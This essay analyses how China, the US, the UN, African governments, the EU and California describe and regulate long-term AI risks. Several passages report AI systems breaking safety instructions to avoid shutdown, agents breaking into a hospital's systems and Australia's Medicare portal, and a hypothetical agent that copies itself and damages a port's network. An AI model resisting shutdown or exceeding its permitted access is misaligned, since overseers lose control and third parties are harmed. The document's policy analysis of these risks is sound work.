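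In June 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry issued eight principles for governing AI. Most resemble the principles that OECD members had endorsed a month earlier. But the committee also asked, under "agile governance", for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. The EU's expert group had just cut its passage on that subject to a footnote. The Chinese committee didn't specify a harm or a date, which probably made it easier to keep the request in the document.

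The same committee wrote in September 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. The context was a modest recommendation that people be free to decline an AI service, leave a conversation with a machine and halt a system at any time.

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The initiative repeated the phrase about human control, this time as an instruction to AI developers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes other passages, in which the Chinese government called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for AI technology to be shared on open-source terms, and backed UN discussions of an international institution to govern AI. The initiative also added foreign powers to the dangers China had described,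 objecting to countries that use AI to interfere in the affairs of others or form exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

TC260's requirements of early 2024 treat both long-term risks from AI and politically forbidden content as matters of *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The committee told companies to watch for long-term risks and to be careful with any model that has the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". It also told them to suspend a user who enters "illegal" or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, and it listed incitement to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks of AI-generated content.

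TC260's framework of September 2024 separates risks that come from the technology itself from risks that come from its use. The first group includes biased data, stolen models and foreign governments cutting off the supply of chips and software. The second includes help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI will one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This is much more explicit than the "issues of control" that governments agreed on at Bletchley, though a standards committee can write things that a head of government would not sign. In the second version, a year later, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and added a separate category for AI's wider effects on society.

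Chinese officials are genuinely concerned about loss of control, though it is one of many concerns they have. Their concern grew at roughly the time when American officials were dropping the subject.

### What Chinese developers have published

Chinese companies have published much less on extreme risks than Chinese scientists have. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese firm is on METR's list of published policies.

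In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. They agreed to test their models by attacking them, to set up safety teams and to be more open about what they do. Seven American companies made similar commitments to the White House in 2023. The Chinese companies did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

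In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, published a framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that nobody should cross. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and found that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category from its own framework in April 2025.

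Chinese developers may care about these risks even if they say little about them publicly. They answer first to regulators, who can demand tests in private, and they have fewer reasons than Anthropic or OpenAI to publicize their concerns. But outsiders cannot check concerns that companies keep private, and the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek low grades partly because they had published so little.

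### What a search for warnings can find

Wasil and Durgin studied how experts in China and the United States describe extreme risks from advanced AI. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for general AI and found further terms in the results, including those for existential risk and alignment. For China, they preferred statements by officials and by scholars at institutions that advise the government, and Durgin translated those statements that had no English version. For the United States, they relied mostly on politicians and on testimony to Congress.

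They found much the same fears in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, an engineer better known for helping build China's internet censorship, described AI that harms people to defend its own "right to survive". Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI to uranium. In Washington, Dario Amodei told senators about existential risk, and Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Some Chinese and Western scientists had also signed joint statements. In one, they asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and recommended "red lines", with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

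None of this shows how common such fears are, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their search could find ten worried officials in each country, even if only twenty officials had spoken about AI in one country and two thousand had in the other. They say their approach was not meant to be systematic.

The lists also draw on different kinds of sources. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, four come from scientists and three from TC260, but two of the TC260 passages are about censoring content, which leaves one government text about advanced AI. Of the five American quotations, three come from members of Congress and another from Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. The study is therefore good evidence that some eminent scientists in both countries fear the same things, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials share those fears. TC260's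 framework, published later that year, considerably strengthens the evidence that they do.

### Do the same words hide different things?

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the vocabulary governments share is misleading because they are governing different things. They say European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make more reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure on which social order depends. They call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that governments have no common object to coordinate on.

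To test this they collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They do not list the rest or give the number of documents. A program moved a window of fifteen terms along each text, one step at a time, and noted which terms fell inside the window together. They then scored each pair:

score(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

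P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that two terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they never appear apart. These were the closest companions of "safety":

| Texts | Word | Closest terms and scores |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | safety | health 0.52, security 0.32 |
| United States | safety | robustness 0.38, reliability 0.34 |
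| China | *anquan* | stability 0.24, evaluation 0.23, rights and interests 0.23 |

They also measured which terms were most central in each network. These terms referred to legal procedures such as conformity assessment in the European texts, fields such as education and employment in the American texts, and the labelling of AI-generated content in the Chinese texts.

The pattern fits the study's theory well, but the evidence for it is weak. The study counts the overlapping windows of text in which a word appears, so a single mention counts fifteen times. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in fifteen windows, which means each word occurs about once. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property could therefore rest on a single sentence.

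The Chinese result has a different problem, which is that it depends on the scoring formula. "Stability" appears with *anquan* in 128 of its 135 windows, and "rights and interests" does so in all 75 of its windows. "Stability" still scores higher, because the formula favours the more common word when both nearly always appear near *anquan*. Guo and Zhang conclude from the top place of "stability" that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". With a slightly different formula, they could have concluded that it is synonymous with protecting people's rights. The Chinese word for stability can also refer to a computer server rather than a society, and word counts don't distinguish the two uses.

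The European result is the most reliable because "safety" appears in 715 of the 975 windows for "health". But much of this overlap comes from a stock phrase about health, safety and fundamental rights that recurs throughout the AI Act.

None of the study's tables contains a term for loss of control, catastrophe or extinction, which is the main difficulty in applying it to long-term risks. The most frequent term in the American texts is "automated system", with 209 mentions against 151 for "AI". American officials tend to use that phrase for software that screens job applicants or benefit claims. The study mostly describes everyday regulation, where the three governments do apply their rules to different things.

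Chinese and American officials may still be able to cooperate on a narrower danger even if they mean different things by "safety". American and Soviet officials had very different ideas of security, but they could agree to count missiles because both sides knew what a missile was. Whether Washington and Beijing can agree on loss of control depends less on what each means by "safety" in general than on whether they can describe an event that both would recognise as a loss of control.

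### Three meetings in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi had three chances to discuss AI in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) reports that they discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing but signed nothing. A governance centre at Fudan University (2026) viewed the meeting more favourably, writing that it had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

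American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. After the Washington summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

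The American and Chinese governments used different names for the dialogue they agreed to establish. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese side evidently saw it differently, since *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, refers only to "artificial intelligence".

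The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" (SI), researchers' term for the most extreme kind of AI, to refer to any AI. An "SI incident" sounds like the escape of a machine that nobody can outwit, but it could be a chatbot leaking a customer's address. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump himself has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

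Neither announcement defined an incident, and the Chinese statement was a single page that Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described as "light on details". Without a shared definition, Guo and Zhang's worry becomes a practical problem. If an AI agent broke out of a test and into a hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents have done elsewhere, both governments would probably call it an incident. If a chatbot spread banned political material, Chinese officials could report it as a failure of *anquan*, and American officials would wonder why they had reported it. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, American officials would want to use the channel, and Chinese officials might take that as an accusation.

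Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint", and adds that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Given how Trump uses the word, nobody outside the room can tell whether they discussed machines cleverer than people or the AI industry in general. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day. Trump can reject global regulation and still agree to guardrails with China, because a deal between two governments is not a global rule.

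The second phrase came from Xi, who said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and does not report that Trump agreed. It reports Trump's remarks on bilateral relations and Taiwan but none on AI, and it does not mention guardrails. Chinese officials had been using Xi's phrase since 2021, when it referred to a person's right to switch a service off, so repeating it was not a new concession.

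The third concerned war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in more than one way. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

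The first and last versions are different promises. Suppose a general approves the launch of a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets. This satisfies the last version, because a human was involved in the launch. The first version would require a human to be involved in every choice of target. An army that expected to fight with drones would easily accept the last version but might well refuse the first.

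No written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting also omits it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but the public has only American accounts of the agreement, and there are three versions. The two governments came closest to a written commitment on military matters in September, when they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

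The two governments disagree most clearly over who is dangerous. In the same interview, Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions as "proper", but they are a safety risk under TC260's framework, which lists the cutting off of chips and software among the risks to AI *anquan*.

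## How have the United Nations and countries without leading developers described these risks?

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the leading general-purpose AI models. Most governments therefore have no major developer of their own to regulate, but many still talk about AI. According to Global Issues, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, separately counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*.

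The figures 3, 39 and 135 each measure something different, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, although attention has plainly grown a great deal. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that when he raised AI in his own speech in 2017, "only two other leaders even uttered the words". The figure of 3 is therefore probably Guterres plus two leaders who mentioned AI, whether or not it worried them. The figure of 39 is from Diplo, which counted mentions in the 2023 speeches with help from an AI system. The figure of 135 is Gill's for 2026, and covers leaders who expressed concern over a whole week of meetings.

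Leaders may also mention AI without having long-term risk in mind. In 2023 Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, talked about schoolboys who had used AI to make pornographic images of a girl. Ethiopia's deputy prime minister said one sentence about AI, on using it responsibly. Indonesia's foreign minister said that developing countries needed access to safe digital technology to grow.

### What leaders said in 2023

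Britain and Israel gave two of the strongest warnings that year. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, read out the one-sentence statement on extinction, a month before Rishi Sunak did the same in London. Dowden said that the leading companies aimed to build superintelligence and that some of the people working on it thought it was only a few years away. He expected the main risks to come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". But he rejected a pause because he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel warned of lost jobs, crime and AI-driven wars, and then of an "even greater threat", self-taught machines that could eventually control people.

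Malta's speaker complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and described six pilot projects in areas such as healthcare and traffic management. Yet Malta also wanted more international cooperation on AI, so countries that support global action are not always worried about catastrophe.

Most speakers fell in between. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, worried about fake news and democracy, and said the climate crisis was taking up all the attention. Singapore's foreign minister feared that AI weapons would leave leaders too little time to decide, which could start a war by accident. Somalia's prime minister spoke of "new and terrifying threats" but did not specify any.

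Dowden and Netanyahu spoke most plainly about machines escaping control, and both boasted of their countries' AI industries in the same speeches. They expected their own countries to help build these machines. Leaders of countries without such an industry mostly worried about how other people would use AI.

### What the UN called the danger, and what it set up

Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He read the UN Charter's concern for succeeding generations as a mandate to deal with "long-term global risks", and said that AI posed such a risk. He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which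 inspects nuclear sites, as one model.

Jack Clark of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave AI's development to companies alone. He spoke about misuse and unpredictable behaviour but did not mention extinction. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He also said that current systems had no real understanding, and that it might take decades to find a practical reason for a superintelligence to protect people.

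Mozambique's deputy foreign minister was more definite than most. He said that fears of AI becoming impossible to control safely were warranted, and that if "credible evidence" of an existential risk emerged, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. This rule works less well for a danger that might give no clear evidence until people could no longer act on it, though it is sensible for most others. He also did not say what evidence would be enough.

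An advisory body that Guterres had appointed delivered its final report in September 2024. In remarks that the United Nations published, he endorsed its proposals, which included an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data and a "small AI Office". Such an office could organise meetings, but it would have far less power than nuclear inspectors.

That same week, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Just Security also reports that Guterres called the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, "in particular, artificial intelligence", two existential threats. He was now using the word "existential" himself, after attributing it to AI's creators in 2023. But he went on to explain that AI would change nearly everything, from work and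 education to culture and politics, which describes upheaval rather than a threat to human survival.

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. According to Klare, governments agreed at the launch of the dialogue that September to hold further sessions in 2026 and 2027, although the American delegate had rejected global governance the day before.

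The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released in July, has some of the plainest language on loss of control to come from the UN. The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that in laboratory tests some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. This dilemma is a problem for Mozambique's rule for a treaty.

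The report does not represent the UN's views, and the panel is not allowed to recommend policies. The panel's chairs stressed different dangers when they launched the report. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa feared that humanity, on its present course, "will fail to realize the gains", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

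In September, on the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines a loss of control as people no longer being able to "reliably" direct, restrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said researchers had long expected such a loss to require three things: a goal the system's developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

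### Who had never been in the room

The first full session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. The meetings at Bletchley and of the G7 had been far smaller. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, which cannot be literally true, since UNESCO's 193 members had adopted a text on the ethics of AI in 2021. He may have meant something closer to a figure the panel quotes from the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, play no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

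At Geneva he drew three warnings from the panel's report. On speed, he warned that systems were acting with less and less human oversight. On power, he said that a few companies and countries held the computing power and talent, and on truth, that lies made by machines could persuade as well as facts. He named four priorities for the dialogue. The first was safety, including common standards for frontier systems, and much of what he said about it concerned children. The others were human rights, help for poorer countries, and disclosure of how much energy and water data centres use.

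With 193 governments taking part, a long agenda is hard to avoid, and the risk of losing control of AI has to share it with water use and toys that talk to children. But a government that attended out of concern for its water supply has also heard the panel's warning about losing control.

### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. By then Mottley had moved AI well up her own agenda. Guterres asked governments "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). When he spoke to reporters at the close, he put it more modestly and asked them to "begin discussions" on one. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted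 it to contain:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can apply all this.

Gill had said three days earlier that the document would be something countries could use to build up their own arrangements for AI safety. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. This could be quite useful to a government with no specialists. For example, an official in a small health ministry might have to decide whether a foreign chatbot is safe for patients. An agreed set of tests that the official could run in the local language would save years of work, and the developer would not have to prepare for different tests in each country.

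The source of the oversight is less clear. An evaluator needs access to a model before release, which only the developer or its home government can grant. If the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, no developer has to provide that access. In 2023 Guterres hoped for a body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By 2026 he described the danger at least as gravely but asked for considerably less. He was probably being realistic, since the American government had spent more than a year rejecting anything stronger. He leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will fall to a successor whom member states have not yet chosen.

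The summit, which did not aim for a negotiated text, issued a call to action asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also wanted shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

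Guterres raised two concerns about control that day. He said he would advise his successor that people had to control AI properly in order to "maintain control of our world". He also called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", meaning a transfer from states to a small number of companies and individuals. This second concern could arise even if a company fully controlled its models, because governments might still have no power over the company. Norway and Finland called for human control without specifying which humans should have it.

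### What African governments have written

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined how African governments have described AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten countries and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the African Union's strategy and the national strategies of twelve countries, according to their introduction, or thirteen, according to their results.

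The collection was too small and varied for a computer program to sort reliably, so the researchers read every document in full and rated it by hand. They judged each strategy's overall tone, how strongly it presented AI as a route to development, how prominent safety was, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They separated "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software and surveillance, from "structural" risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable. These include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

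Every strategy scored high on development. The ratings for safety varied much more:

| Prominence of safety | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | South Africa, Kenya, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda |

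Iluobe and Selvan found that where governments did discuss safety, they overwhelmingly meant immediate risks. Governments paid little attention to concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of frontier systems, though Morocco went further than the others in discussing advanced AI.

The finding is plausible and fits what most leaders of countries without leading developers said at the UN in 2023, but it is hard to check. The main conclusion depends on a distinction between proximate and structural risks, which readers cannot see in the ratings because they have a single column for safety. The study does not list the 35 documents or report whether a second reader would have rated them the same way. Kenya's strategy itself describes "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, which sound similar to the dependence and concentration that are supposed to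 be missing.

Of the nine countries in both columns of the table, four (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) gave safety less prominence in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. This may reflect the audience, since a leader who wants investment has little reason to dwell on risk. Iluobe and Selvan open with "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

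Iluobe and Selvan argue that even poor countries with other urgent problems should not postpone work on AI safety, because disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs are already happening. That is true, but these are the risks African governments do discuss. Iluobe and Selvan make a better case for attending to structural risks when they argue that choices about infrastructure and standards are difficult to reverse, and that other people are making them now. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

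### Is being left out a long-term risk?

Many governments of countries without leading AI developers would say that the gravest danger is being left out. Brazil's President Lula told the 2024 General Assembly that the world was moving towards a "true oligopoly of knowledge", and Malawi's president, Lazarus Chakwera, said that AI was giving some nations unfair advantages. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres said that a few rich countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

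Unequal access to computing power raises concerns beyond fairness. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. If a country ran its hospitals, tax office and courts on a foreign model, it could not inspect or repair the model, and the supplier could raise the price or cut off access. After ten years, the people who knew how to do the work without AI would have retired. The country would then have lost much of its ability to govern itself, and it might not be able to get it back. This would count as a long-term risk even if the AI always followed instructions.

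A small example came in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models on American orders. Customers in other countries lost access to them, and their own governments had no say in the decision.

Most countries depend on imports for their aircraft and many of their medicines, and they remain independent. But they usually have several suppliers, and an aircraft keeps flying for a while after a dispute with the country that made it, whereas an AI model that runs on foreign computers can be cut off the same day.

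Governments can reduce this risk by using models that anyone can download, because no supplier can take them back. But the UN panel points out that people can also remove the safeguards from such models, and that the developer cannot see who is misusing them. A policy that makes countries less dependent can therefore make catastrophic misuse more likely, at least as the models become more dangerous.

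People who worry most about catastrophe make a strong counterargument that a fair share of a technology is worth little if the technology escapes everyone's control. A virus designed with AI, or a system that nobody could stop, would reach even countries that had never bought AI products. Countries without developers may also suffer first. Gill said that AI risks "don't recognize borders" and cited a World Bank report that counted 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are roughly 25 low-income countries, so most of them must have none. Even Australia, a rich country with many specialists, took months to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal.

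This reply shows that poorer countries have a stake in preventing a global failure, but not that they should put it first. A health ministry in Malawi can do almost nothing to make a laboratory in San Francisco more careful, but it can decide which systems its hospitals depend on. Exclusion and loss of control also call for different spending. Regional pools of chips mainly help with the first, and tests inside frontier labs mainly help with the second. Incident response teams are one of the few measures that help with both, and six of them cost very little compared with AI investment.

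In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". The switch would help if a product Barbados had bought was failing, but not if an agent attacked from abroad, as in the Medicare case. Liability is more useful against such attacks because it gives the developer a reason to be careful wherever the victim is.

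Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could refuse both terms and lose little revenue. In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a country's market. If enough countries without developers set the same condition together, refusing it would become expensive because companies would lose customers in all of them.

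## Have institutions and laws kept pace with the words?

California, the US federal government and the European Union could each force terms on a frontier lab, because the labs have their offices there or need the customers there. Barbados could not do this alone. The three larger governments all took years to move from describing long-term risks to requiring anything of developers, and the US federal government has since gone back to requiring almost nothing.

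The table gives the year of each first step, with the number of years since the first mention in brackets.

| | First official mention | Standing body | Voluntary commitment | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2016 | 2023 (7) | 2023 (7) | 2023 (7), revoked in 2025 |
| California | 2018 | None of its own | None | 2025 (7) |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | 2023 (2) | 2023 (2) | None after 5 years |
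| European Union | 2018 | 2024 (6) | 2023 (5) | 2024 (6) |
| China | 2019 | 2025 (6) | 2024 (5) | 2023 (4) |
| Leading developers | 2015 | 2014 (−1) | 2018 (3) | 2023 (8) |

A mention counts if an official text discussed risks from AI much more advanced than existing systems, even sceptically. Legal duties appear under the year a government adopted them, though some took effect a year or more later. For developers, the last column shows when a government first imposed a duty on them, through President Biden's executive order. The −1 means that press reports of Google's AI ethics board came out the year before OpenAI's founding statement.

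Several of these dates are open to dispute:

- California's legislature passed a resolution in 2018 endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". But the principles came from a Future of Life Institute conference, and the state did nothing further. Counting from its first serious bill, in 2024, the gap is one year.
- The EU's 2018 text was an advisory group's draft, and the group cut most of the passage. Counting from Ursula von der Leyen's speech in 2023, the gap is again one year.
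- China's 2019 principles named no particular harm, and its 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly about content. The 2025 body is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes.
- The American duty came from an executive order. Congress has passed no comparable law in the ten years since the 2016 report.
- Shane Legg's interview dates from 2011, which would make the developers' gap twelve years, but he was speaking for himself.

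This measure is not very solid, because changing the starting point can cut it from seven years to one. But under any reasonable choice of dates, early awareness did not lead to early law. The United States was the first government to name the risk, in 2016, but has no federal statute. Britain followed in 2021 and later set up the first state testing institute, but still has no dedicated AI act. The EU, whose experts had played down the danger in 2019, now has the broadest binding law of any of them.

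The most likely reason is lucky timing. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products. When ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add a chapter on general-purpose models, while British ministers had no bill to amend. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the EU also regulates products more readily than Britain or the United States does.

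### From a fear to a definition

A court cannot enforce a law against "existential risk" unless someone has defined the term. European and Californian lawmakers solved this problem in very different ways.

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out three conditions that a systemic risk must meet under the AI Act. It must come from abilities at the level of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model. The definition mentions the market because the EU passed the act under its powers over the single market. It includes no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

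Lawmakers used computing power to decide which models carry such risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or individual calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California set its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would cross the European threshold in just under twelve days and the Californian one in just under four months.

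Before training a model, developers know roughly how much computing power it will need, so they can tell whether the law will apply. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a less accurate one as training methods improve. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years by an equally capable one that needs about 1.1 × 10^25. The new model would still be slightly over the European threshold, but Californian law would not treat it as a frontier model.

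The Commission can change its threshold without a new act, but California's Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature, once a year from 2027. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed this power, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The European definition also changes as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the list of models with systemic risk may change as the technology advances and as society adapts. That makes sense for fake images, which people learn to distrust, but less sense for biological weapons. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2025 could still do so in 2028, no matter how many stronger models existed by then.

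The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more concrete. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the act, and those who do must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code seems to have changed what at least one developer publishes. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it listed manipulation in its 2026 document on complying with the new laws.

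California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, does contain numbers. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

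- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded information that is already publicly available in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices.

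The figure of 50 came out of negotiation. A draft before the California State Assembly had "more than 100 people", with the same billion dollars. Both thresholds are tiny compared with what researchers usually mean by catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' examples start at 20,000 times as many people and 100 times as much money as the final law. The low thresholds are sensible, because a legislature that wants to prevent a million deaths should also pay attention to an incident that killed sixty people.

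The phrase "a single incident" narrows the law more, because it excludes mass unemployment and the gradual handover of control that British officials described in 2023. European officials could try to classify that handover as harm to "the society as a whole", but nobody has tested whether a court would agree.

### An escape that costs $400 million

Suppose a large Californian developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it in California and Europe. An agent running on the model copies the model's files to rented computers. It then breaks into a port's network to find more computing power and ruins $400 million of equipment. Staff shut down the copies after four days, and nobody is hurt.

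In California, the developer would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Whether it had to depends on whether the escape was one of these four things:

1. Unauthorised access to the model's files, or copying or changing them, that results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt, so this does not apply.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The developer would say that $400 million is not a catastrophe under the statute. The state could reply that the escape carried a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, and that part of that risk came true. Either side might win.
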